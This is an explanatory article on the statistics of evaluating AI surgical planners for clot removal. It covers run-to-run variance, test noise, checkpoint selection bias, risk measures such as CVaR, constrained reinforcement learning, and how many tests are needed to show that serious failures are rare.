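Better average performance doesn't guarantee more repeatable training. TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median than TD-MPC but a wider spread across runs. On five Atari games, the near-worst runs of Rainbow, a newer method, beat the near-best runs of the older DQN, yet the two had similar spreads. Rescaling the signals inside the network, a remedy that adds little computation, narrowed the spread for PPO but mostly left it unchanged for SAC.

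### Is it the planner or the test?

The number after the ± sometimes measures variation between episodes rather than between training runs. An episode either succeeds or fails, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its average. For a reported success rate of 93 ± 27%, that standard deviation is √(0.93 × 0.07) = 0.255, or 25.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 27. Reading the 27 as the spread between planners would imply that some succeed 66% of the time and others 120%, which is impossible.

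Such a figure gives no information about training runs, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the same however the failures fall among the planners. Let pᵢ be the true success rate of the planner from run i, and p̄ the average over runs. Then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the variation between runs, and the second is the variation between episodes within a run. The first term is zero if every planner succeeds 93% of the time, and the second is zero if 93% of the planners always succeed and the rest always fail. The total is 0.065 in both cases, and the figure after the ± is also the same for both.

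To separate the two, a developer has to test several planners repeatedly and keep their scores apart. When each planner runs n episodes, the scores vary as follows:

variance of scores = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n

Testing each planner on more episodes reduces the variance from testing but not the variance between planners. Cowling trained SmolVLA, a pretrained planner, on the same 50 demonstrations with four seeds, and the resulting planners succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 episodes. The variance of those success rates is 0.083. Testing on ten episodes would contribute about 0.021 of this, leaving 0.062 for real differences between the planners, or a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Four seeds give only a rough estimate, and this was one of the more extreme results in the study.

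The four SmolVLA planners all started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the examples and the random noise. The planners differed mainly in whether they moved the arm at all. The demonstrations began with a few seconds before the operator moved, and some planners apparently learned to stay still. With 200 demonstrations, the four planners never started the arm in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. Once the arm had started, they did about equally well.

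*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a larger study of the same kind, retested trained networks in simple simulated grid worlds. Individual scores changed, but the averages hardly did. Test noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. The rest reflected real differences between the trained networks, including the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps. The clinical equivalent would be a planner that handles one patient's arteries better than another's. A developer can detect this only by testing every planner in several anatomies.

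### How many seeds are enough?

The number of training runs needed depends on whether the developer wants to know the average or to find the bad runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) studied the average in *CRAX*, training eight methods with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks where the robot must avoid hazards or respect limits. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean. It narrowed to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, then improved slowly. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest, where training occasionally produced no useful planner.

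On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, while later runs gave different ones. The researchers could not have known this from the three-seed results alone.

Finding the bad runs takes more seeds than estimating the average. If 30% of runs fail, as with the pendulum, three seeds will all succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). If 10% fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 59% with five seeds and 12% with 20. At that rate, a developer needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

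Other robotics papers from 2026 used two or three seeds and mostly found small differences:

- *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared four ways of processing camera images with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points, and all three seeds ranked the four in the same order. The researchers divided by three where the usual estimate from a sample divides by two, which would raise the largest figure to 2.1. Each score was also an average over 12 tasks, so a planner could get better at one task and worse at another without much change in the total.
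- Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained planners on four simulated tasks with three seeds. The final success rates differed by at most 10 points, on a task where they were 82.5%, 85% and 92.5%. With 40 test episodes per planner, three equally good planners would typically differ by about 9 points. The other three tasks ended at 95% or above, which leaves little room for seeds to differ.
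- *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) covers planners that learned to reach goals from recorded data. Its researchers call the variance between seeds small, at 0.001 to 0.006. Taking the square root gives a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 points of success, which a hospital might not call small. For two of the four methods, the more successful settings were often the more variable ones.

Testing the same planner again can also change its score. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 imitation-trained planners three times each, using the same 1,150 episodes and random seeds every time. The success rates of half the planners still moved by more than 1.4 points, and one moved by 4.1. The study also trained 25 configurations with two seeds each. The typical gap between seeds was no larger than the changes on re-testing, but the largest gap was 25% of the average success rate, compared with 14% for the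 largest change on re-testing. Only a few pairs of seeds differed far more than the typical pair, so a study with one or two configurations could easily miss them.

Re-testing is noisier on a physical robot because there are fewer episodes. Cowling ran 12 planners twice on the same ten placements, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. He would have expected about 44 changes if every episode had been an independent draw, so a success on one placement was only weak evidence of success there next time. He calculates that two ten-episode tests must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. One diffusion policy scored 7 of 10 and 2 of 10 six days later. Another scored 0 of 10 twice, while a planner trained on the same demonstrations with a different seed scored 6. Both missed the ball on most first attempts, but the better one usually recovered. For ACT and π₀.₅, another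 pretrained planner, he found no clear difference between seeds, though his tests could have detected only a very large one.

### One patient, one planner

A hospital would use one frozen planner for all its operations, so a patient's risk would depend on that planner and not on the others the same method might have produced. One could therefore argue that variation between training runs is a problem for the developer, not the patient. On this view, a method that fails in nine runs out of ten would be acceptable if the tenth planner were good and tests could prove it.

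Test results apply only to the planner that was tested. If the developer retrains it, for instance to add new patients' scans, the new planner is another draw from the distribution of planners that training can produce, and the old results don't describe it. The regulator decides whether such an update needs new approval, but there is a statistical reason to test again either way.

Claims about a method also need several runs. The March 2025 study of clot removal, for instance, reported only one planner per reward. In one comparison, the success rate was 15 points lower with the force penalty. If each planner had 80 test episodes, as the best one did, chance in the tests alone would rarely produce a drop that large, but an unlucky training run could.

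Run-to-run variation also matters when developers choose which planner to freeze, because they usually test many and take the one with the highest score. A training run of 20 million steps, with a test every 250,000, produces 80 checkpoints (saved versions of the planner). Suppose each has a true success rate of 85% and is tested independently on 50 episodes. The average checkpoint will succeed in 42 or 43 episodes. The highest-scoring one will typically succeed in 48, or 96%, and has a 98% chance of scoring at least 94%.

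The developer then has a planner with an apparent success rate of 96% and a true rate of 85%. The ordinary confidence interval for 48 successes in 50 runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, which excludes the true rate, because the interval is valid only if she picked the planner before seeing its score. Choosing among fewer planners reduces the error, but the best of ten would still typically score 92%.

In real training runs, neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, and if they also face the same test episodes, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the exaggeration. Some checkpoints are also truly better than others, so picking the highest score is still sensible. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on rules for making this choice and treats the early phase of training separately because performance is highly unstable then.

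The variance split shows roughly how much to discount the winner's score. If test noise makes up 16% of the variance between scores, as it did for the network with memory, a planner that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8.4 points better than average. At 37% noise, the figure is 6.3 points. For an unbiased estimate, the developer has to retest the chosen planner on episodes that weren't used to choose it. Those episodes should come from new anatomies, because a planner that won on two patients' arteries may have done so partly because it suited those arteries.

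The fresh tests should also measure more than success. The language models that differed only in rounding had fairly similar success rates but reported their failures at very different rates. Similarly, two guidewire planners that reach the target equally often could press on the vessel wall with very different force.

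## How much should rare failures count against a better average?

Once a developer has measured a planner's failures, someone has to decide how much each kind matters. The decision is hardest when the planner that does less harm on average also causes the worst injuries. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often those injuries occur and whether one fault could hurt many patients at once. The rest is about how to weigh risk, which decision theorists have not settled.

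Two hypothetical planners each carry out 1,000 procedures. Planner A causes 50 delays and one perforation, and planner B causes 200 delays and no perforations. If a delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a perforation as 100, A causes 150 units in total and B causes 200. A therefore does less harm on average, but many people would still hesitate to choose it.

### Five ways to score two planners

A risk measure combines the possible harms of a procedure and their probabilities into one number. In the table, Z is the harm from one procedure, α is 1%, and the figures assume that the rates observed in the 1,000 procedures are the planners' true rates.

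| Measure | Formula | Planner A | Planner B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | E[Z], the sum of each harm × its probability | 0.15 | 0.20 | Whether many patients share the harm or a few bear most of it |
| Worst case | Largest possible Z | 100 | 1 | How likely the worst outcome is |
| Failure probability | P(Z > h), here with h = 10 | 0.1% | 0% | How far the harm exceeds h, and all harm below h |
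| Value at risk (VaR) | Smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α | 1 | 1 | How bad the cases beyond z are |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_s(Z) ds | 10.9 | 1 | All harm outside the worst 1% |

The worst 1% of 1,000 procedures is ten procedures. For A, these are the perforation and nine of the delays, so its CVaR is (100 + 9) / 10 = 10.9. For B, they are ten delays, so its CVaR is 1.

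The simpler formula of Chan and colleagues averages every case at or beyond the cut-off, including ties. It would give A only 2.9, because all 50 of A's delays tie at the cut-off and are averaged with the perforation. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided ties in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) by assuming that losses vary smoothly, and later extended the measure to other kinds of loss in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). The table uses the version from Majumdar and Pavone's *How Should a Robot Assess Risk* (2017), which counts only enough of the tied cases to fill the worst 1%.

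VaR gives both planners a score of 1, and would do so even if the perforation were a million times worse. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a robot choosing between two options, one with a 20% chance of a cost of 3 and the other with a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion. VaR at 30% favours the second option because its next-worst cost is 1.99 instead of 2. A limit on failure probability also ignores how severe a failure is. It suits events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but it treats a small tear and a fatal one alike if both count as failures.

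Adding a penalty for variance can favor the worse controller. Suppose one controller has a loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and its rival has the same losses except that the 1 becomes a 2. The rival is never better, yet its mean plus variance is lower, at 3.44 compared with 3.75. The rule picks the rival because its losses are closer together. Judging by the worst case instead leads to inaction. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a self-driving car built never to crash would stay in the garage.

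CVaR equals the average when α is 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. Planner B has the better CVaR when α is below 15%, and planner A does when α is above 15%. CVaR isn't enough on its own either, because B could delay all 1,000 patients without changing its CVaR at α = 1%.

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover each robot's risk. They propose six axioms for a sensible deposit. For example, if one robot costs less than another in every outcome, it must not need a larger deposit, and two robots together must not need more than the sum of their separate deposits. VaR breaks the axiom about two robots, and mean plus variance breaks five of the six. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six, so the axioms rule out some bad measures but leave the choice between A and B open.

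### Minimise expected harm

A hospital network that performs enough procedures will almost certainly see less total harm with A. Over 1,000 procedures, A has about a 26% chance of doing more harm than B, because it may cause two or more perforations. Over 10,000 procedures the chance is about 7%, and over 100,000 it is practically zero.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that a designer or regulator should be risk neutral, caring only about the average result, because she decides for many copies of a machine at once and their combined results are nearly certain to be close to that average. An individual user facing a single risky choice will often accept a worse average for more security. Thoma sees nothing necessarily irrational or immoral in that, so a machine acting on one person's behalf should be able to do the same. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky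 choices on our behalf* (2021) explains that the two viewpoints can conflict even when the machines don't affect one another.

In medicine, following each patient's preference can increase total harm. Suppose each of 100,000 patients, asked separately, would prefer planner B. A regulator who follows their wishes prevents about 100 perforations but causes about 15,000 extra delays, which is more total harm by the patients' own ratings of those harms. Before planned surgery, a hospital could describe both planners and let each patient choose. A stroke patient often can't make that choice, so someone else has to make it for her.

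Consistency is another argument for using expected harm. Someone who prefers B accepts 150 extra delays to prevent one perforation. If she thinks a perforation is 100 times as bad as a delay, then by her own estimate the extra delays do more harm than the perforation would. If she still thinks the trade is right, she should rate a perforation as more than 150 times as bad as a delay, and then B has the lower average harm as well. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a blog post about the philosopher Lara Buchak, makes the general point about expected utility theory. Under that theory, people put a value on each outcome and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The post argues that a person who departs from the theory has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what the options are worth.

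### Give the tail extra weight

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that a rational person can care about more than the average. In her example, Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to a coin-flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally, but he dislikes the gamble as a whole because it could leave him with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain these preferences only by assuming that the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first, which is false of Bob.

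Buchak also uses a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. Both choices are still easy to understand, because the 1% chance of nothing matters more when the alternative is a guaranteed $1 million.

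Her own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that represents a person's attitude to risk. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a probability p of a better outcome x₂, the two theories give:

expected utility = u(x₁) + p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

risk-weighted utility = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

Here u is the value of an outcome. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of improvement counts as only 25%, and the coin-flip is worth $25 to Bob. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each improvement in turn. If u is harm with a minus sign, the planners score:

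A: −100 + 99 × r(0.999) + 1 × r(0.949)

B: −1 + 1 × r(0.8)

With r(p) = p², A scores −0.30 and B scores −0.36, so a person who is quite averse to risk still prefers A. Higher powers of p represent greater aversion, and a person would prefer B only if the power exceeded about 4.1. Someone that cautious would value the $100 coin-flip at less than $6.

A different weighting gives B the advantage much more easily. Majumdar and Pavone show that every measure satisfying their axioms is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different values of α. A mixture that gives 99.5% of the weight to the average and 0.5% to CVaR at 1% is nearly neutral about coin-flips, but it makes the perforation count as roughly 150 delays, which is enough to tie the two planners. Two people who agree to give the tail extra weight can therefore still choose different planners, so a hospital that adopts this approach has to publish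 the weights.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way to attempt this, which Buchak rejects, is to redescribe the outcomes. A perforation that another planner would have avoided could then count as worse than one that nobody could have prevented, and the dispute would be about how much harm to assign to each. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that Buchak's examples treat a gamble in isolation, although her theory is meant to cover a person's whole life. They show that her model becomes risk-seeking under one natural way of placing the Allais gambles in that wider setting. A hospital faces a similar question, since it could treat either one procedure or a whole year's procedures as the gamble.

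### Set a limit that no average can buy off

Some people reject trading perforations against delays. They would require every planner to keep catastrophic failures below a fixed rate and compare averages only among the planners that pass. With a limit of one perforation in 2,000 procedures, only B passes, however many delays A would save.

The main moral argument for the limit is that harms to different people don't add up in the way a comparison of averages requires. If 150 patients each avoid a short delay, none of them gains anything comparable to what the patient with a perforated artery loses. Majumdar and Pavone base their axioms on the assumption that money can express every cost, which a defender of the limit would reject. The limit also has a practical advantage, because people don't have to agree on whether a perforation is as bad as 100 delays or 150, as they would to compare averages.

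But setting the limit requires the same tradeoff it was meant to avoid. A limit of zero would rule out every procedure, and choosing one perforation in 2,000 over one in 1,000 means deciding how much benefit is worth an extra perforation. A fixed limit would also accept a planner just under it no matter how many delays it caused, and reject a much faster planner just over it.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, combines a limit on risk with a weighing of benefits. It treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't require multiplying the two. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, often as a grid of severity against probability. Such a grid can accept frequent delays and reject rare perforations even when the delays add up to more harm. The manufacturer then has to reduce the risks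 through, in order of preference, the design itself, protective measures such as alarms, or warnings. If a risk still exceeds the criteria, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh it, but only if further reduction isn't practicable.

### Reasons that change the estimate

People often defend giving rare failures extra weight by pointing to how bad or how likely the harm is, as Alice does. Those reasons belong in the harm figures or the probabilities. Anyone who corrects those figures and then adds extra weight for the same reason counts it twice.

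Irreversible harm is the clearest case. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues warn in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* that AI-guided decisions in surgery may have irreversible outcomes. A patient who waits a few extra minutes may recover fully, while one who bleeds into the brain may be disabled for decades. The harm figure should include those decades. If including them raises the figure from 100 to more than 150, B is better on average, without any appeal to risk aversion. If the 100 already included them, irreversibility gives no further reason to prefer B.

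Both A and B have uncertain rates of rare failures. Suppose the 1,000 procedures were a test and the true rates are unknown. If B's true perforation rate is zero, A loses its lead when its own rate is above 1.5 per 1,000. One perforation in 1,000 tests is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7 per 1,000 at 95% confidence, and no perforations with a rate of up to about 3 per 1,000. At those upper limits, the average harms are 0.52 for A and 0.50 for B, nearly a tie. A rough best estimate, which treats every rate as equally plausible before the test, is 2 perforations per 1,000 for A and 1 for B. A then keeps its lead, with an average harm of 0.25 compared with 0.30 for B.

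Knowing why B is slow would help more. If it backs away whenever the force on the vessel wall rises, there is good reason to expect it to cause fewer perforations. If it only pauses at junctions, its clean record may be luck.

CVaR can also be read as a pessimistic allowance for uncertainty about the estimated probabilities. CVaR at 1% equals the expected harm under the worst set of probabilities in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as estimated. A's score of 10.9 is the average harm from a planner that causes a perforation in one procedure in ten and a delay in every other procedure. Such a planner would have caused about 100 perforations in the test.

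A fault shared by every copy of a planner is a more serious concern. If a network performs 100,000 procedures a year and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a perforation, there will be about 100 perforations every year. Another network of the same size might have none in most years, but a 1% chance each year of a fault, perhaps after an update to the tracking software, that causes a perforation in one procedure in ten. A year with that fault would have 10,000 perforations.

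Each patient's risk is 1 in 1,000 in both versions, so every measure in the table gives the same result for both when applied to a single patient. The difference appears only in the network's yearly total. In the worst 1% of years, the network averages just under 130 perforations with independent failures and 10,000 with the shared fault. One of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms covers this case, stating that if two costs always rise and fall together, spreading the work between them does not reduce the deposit.

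The shared fault also removes the near-certainty that Thoma's argument relies on. More procedures make the total number of failures predictable only if the failures are more or less independent. Here the long-run average is still 100 perforations a year, but no single year's total is close to 100.

Whether this justifies extra weight depends on the effects of a cluster. Ten thousand perforations in a year could overwhelm the people who treat them, which would make each one more harmful. The network might also have to withdraw the planner from patients who had come to depend on it. On the other hand, a fault that causes a perforation in one procedure in ten is easy to notice, and the developer can correct every copy at once. A network that stopped after the first ten perforations would never approach 10,000. These effects again change the estimate itself, and they could raise or lower it.

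Hospitals could spread the risk by using planners from several training runs, but this would protect only against faults that differ between runs. Clot-removal planners trained by different methods all failed at the left carotid in printed models. If a failure comes from the simulator or the catheter, retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to fix it.

Human errors can also have shared causes. Hashimoto and colleagues cite research from 2003 that traced bile duct injuries in gallbladder surgery to the visual shortcuts surgeons use to recognise anatomy. They also warn that AI mistakes can be less regular and predictable than human ones, and advise hospitals to examine the types of error a system makes as well as their rate. A supervisor who watches for the points where surgeons usually go wrong may miss a planner's failure at a different point.

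After all these corrections, some people will still prefer B, even if they agree that a perforation is as bad as 100 delays, that the rates are right and that procedures fail independently. They are averse to risk in Bob's sense, and choosing B adds 50 units of harm per 1,000 procedures. A patient may reasonably ask for B despite the extra harm, but it is harder to justify a hospital imposing that harm on patients who haven't asked.

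### Compared with which clinician?

The comparison so far has been between two planners, but a hospital's current alternative to a planner is usually a clinician. Manual clot removal has a 1% perforation rate, ten times planner A's hypothetical rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the manual rate covers the whole operation and a planner might only steer the instruments to the clot. Still, a limit of one perforation in 2,000, applied only to machines, could send patients back to a more dangerous manual procedure.

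An average across clinicians also hides differences between them. Suppose half the surgeons in a region cause 1 perforation per 1,000 procedures and the other half cause 9. A planner that causes 3 would beat their average of 5, but it would triple perforations for the better surgeons' patients while cutting them by two thirds for the weaker surgeons' patients. Replacing every surgeon with the planner would reduce the total, but using it only where it improves on the local surgeon would reduce the total further. To do this, a hospital would need each surgeon's own record, which can't be obtained from small comparisons such as the one between a soft robot and two clinicians.

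Some hospitals have no specialist, so their patients have to travel. Suppose the journey does as much harm as five short delays, or 5,000 units per 1,000 patients. The difference between 150 for A and 200 for B is small by comparison, and withholding both planners while experts argue about them would do far more harm than picking the wrong one. This argument applies only to a planner whose performance in patients is known, which isn't yet true of any clot-removal planner.

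A perforation is also more dangerous without the specialist, because nobody on site can repair it. If its harm rises to 300, A's total becomes 350 and B's stays at 200. A remote hospital therefore has more reason than a large one to want a planner, and more reason to choose the one that rarely perforates.

A defender of strict limits might answer that a hospital is responsible for injuries its machine causes but not for those that occur because it has no machine. That distinction is weaker in medicine than elsewhere because a hospital has a duty to treat its patients. Hashimoto and colleagues raise the possibility that a surgeon could be legally negligent either for following a flawed AI recommendation or for ignoring one that was better than her own judgement.

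### Training for the worst cases

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a developer who does nothing special has already chosen to minimise expected harm, at least for whatever harms the reward includes. To train for the tail instead, she can use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over c of: c + (1/α) × E[max(Z − c, 0)]

For planner A with α at 1%, c = 0 gives 15, c = 1 gives 10.9 and c = 2 gives 11.8. The lowest value is the CVaR, and the c that produces it is the VaR. The formula is useful because the training program can start reducing the harm of the worst 1% of episodes before identifying them. It can run a batch of episodes, measure how far each one's harm exceeds the current c, and adjust both c and the policy to lower the formula's value. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the whole problem has no misleading local minimum if the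 harm is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the decisions. The harm from a neural network's policy is generally not convex in its weights, so training can still get stuck in a local minimum.

Rare events also make this kind of training slow. With α at 1%, the program can use only about one episode in a hundred to improve the policy. A batch of 100 episodes from planner A would contain a perforation less than 10% of the time. A simulator with rigid vessel walls would produce none, so the developer would have to train on a substitute such as peak force.

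Training a planner only on CVaR puts little weight on how well it does in ordinary cases. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) instead maximised expected return while keeping CVaR below a limit. Their method also allows several limits at different tail fractions. A guidewire planner could similarly maximise its success rate while keeping the average peak force in the worst 1% of episodes below a stated value.

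Because procedures unfold over many steps, a procedure can also fail a risk limit at the start but meet it after the next step, whatever happens in that step. Suppose a wire is equally likely to enter an easy or a difficult vessel. In the easy vessel the harm is always 0. In the difficult one it is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability, where a negative number means less harm than the limit allows. The developer uses CVaR, the average harm over the worst two thirds of cases, and accepts a score of 0 or lower. Once the wire is in either vessel, the score is 0, so the procedure is acceptable. But from the start there are six equally likely outcomes, and the worst four are 10, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2.5, so the procedure is rejected.

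To avoid this, Majumdar and Pavone recommend scoring the last step first and feeding each score into the step before it. The result is consistent over time but harder to interpret. A surgeon can understand "average harm in the worst 1% of procedures", but a CVaR of a CVaR repeated over 450 steps has no such plain meaning. The method can also become extremely cautious, because each step gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

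Constrained training is more common. The program maximises average reward while keeping the average of a separate cost, such as time spent in contact with a hazard, below a limit. A popular approach multiplies the cost by a penalty that rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. Tomilin and colleagues, whose work on seeds appeared in the previous section, compared ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, with seven methods that account for it. They tested the methods in 24 settings, made up of eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. The table shows five of the eight methods.

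| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit | Settings with the highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the penalty as it learns | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

PPOLag respected the limit most often but seldom earned the most reward. Simply subtracting the cost from the reward worked in only half the settings. The March 2025 clot-removal study penalized force in this simple way.

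The amount of reward a planner gives up for safety varies in these results. PPOLag lost more reward when Tomilin and colleagues tightened its limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they loosened the limit from 25 to 35. In one navigation episode, though, a constrained planner went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for a planner that drove straight through them. Poor tuning also caused part of the apparent loss. On a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the rewards of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

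In this study, a planner counted as safe if its cost averaged less than 25 per episode over 128 test episodes, so many good episodes could offset a few terrible ones. If a developer set the limit on average harm at 0.18, planner A would pass the same kind of test and planner B would fail. To enforce a limit on catastrophes, she would have to give each perforation a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, so that the average cost equals the probability of a perforation. A test of 128 episodes would then be far too small, because planner A, with its one perforation in 1,000, would show none 88% of the time.

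## How many tests show that serious failures are rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a planner causes a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 procedures, a developer needs 2,995 independent tests with no serious failures. A robot running continuously could make that many attempts in a printed artery in about ten days. It is harder to find enough different arteries, which the developer needs because a hundred attempts in one patient's anatomy provide far less evidence than one attempt in each of a hundred patients. The developer can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the cases most likely to go wrong, but must then know how common those cases are.

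### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a planner has the same probability p of a serious failure in every test, and no test affects another. The chance of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true rate were above the bound, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The robot that succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders could have a true failure rate of up to 31%, using the exact bound. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound would be 0.3%.

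If one test fails, the developer adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

A single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

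A good planner can still fail the test by chance. A planner with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure, but a 92% chance of failing at most once in 4,740, so the longer test is less likely to reject a good planner.

The developer has to choose between the two tests before she starts. If she plans 2,995 and extends the test to 4,740 only when she sees a failure, a planner with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If she repairs the planner after a failure, the count goes back to zero.

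A clean record also does not make another of the same length very likely. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, then after n successes in n tests, the chance that the next n all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or slightly more than half. By this formula, the gallbladder robot has a 53% chance of succeeding in all of its next eight tests.

### Episodes are not patients

These calculations assume that tests are independent, but repeated attempts in one anatomy are not. Robertshaw and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes and 20 physical ones with their jugular planners, but in only two anatomies. On the longer stretch, the success rate was 85.6% in the anatomy used for training and 42.0% in the hold-out anatomy. Each figure comes from 250 episodes, so chance variation in the tests can't explain the gap. The study gives fairly precise success rates for two sets of veins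 but little evidence of how the planners would do in a third.

Statisticians describe this with an intra-anatomy correlation, ρ. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between anatomies. At ρ = 0 the anatomy makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 it decides every outcome. If each anatomy has m episodes and there are n episodes in all, then:

effective number of independent episodes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

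With 1,000 episodes spread over 10 anatomies and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the test carries about as much information as 48 independent episodes. The last column of the table gives the approximate bound if no episodes failed.

| Anatomies | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Effective number | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 6% |
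| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same ten anatomies barely increases the effective number of episodes, which cannot exceed the number of anatomies divided by ρ, or 50 in this case.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for perforations. If no episode fails, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the developer has to get it from another source. The gap between the two jugular anatomies implies a value of about 0.34 for ordinary failures. That is probably too high for a comparison among new patients, because the planner had trained on one of the two anatomies.

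An extreme example shows why the number of anatomies matters so much. Suppose 1 patient in 20 has arteries in which the planner always causes a perforation. A random sample of ten anatomies would include none of these patients 60% of the time, and running more episodes in the same ten would then never reveal the danger.

A robot could complete 2,995 physical attempts in a little over ten days if each took five minutes, the time limit in the jugular tests. But if ρ is 0.2, repeated attempts in one anatomy count for at most five independent tests, so a developer would need at least 599 anatomies to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The largest hold-out set in the clot-removal studies had ten anatomies. The episodes also share a simulator and a type of catheter, and the formula does not correct for errors that affect every episode.

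### Cars and aircraft

Developers of driverless cars faced the same statistical problem earlier. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The right-hand column below applies their formulas to vessel perforation, using the 1% rate for manual clot removal.

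| Goal | Road deaths (miles) | Reported crashes (miles) | Perforations (procedures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 1.6 million | 299 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million | about 9,600 |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 65 million | about 12,400 |

For the second row, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, however rare failures are, so testing has to continue until that many occur. The amount of testing in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% improvement in the machine. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

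Perforations are much more common per procedure than deaths are per mile, so the number of tests needed is much smaller. A trial of 299 patients is feasible, but proving a modest improvement would take many hospitals, and the rate to beat may change in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock note that the American road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure, and that any single year's figure is only an estimate. The 1% perforation rate is also an estimate, and it may fall if manual technique improves.

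Permitted failure rates in aviation are much lower. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

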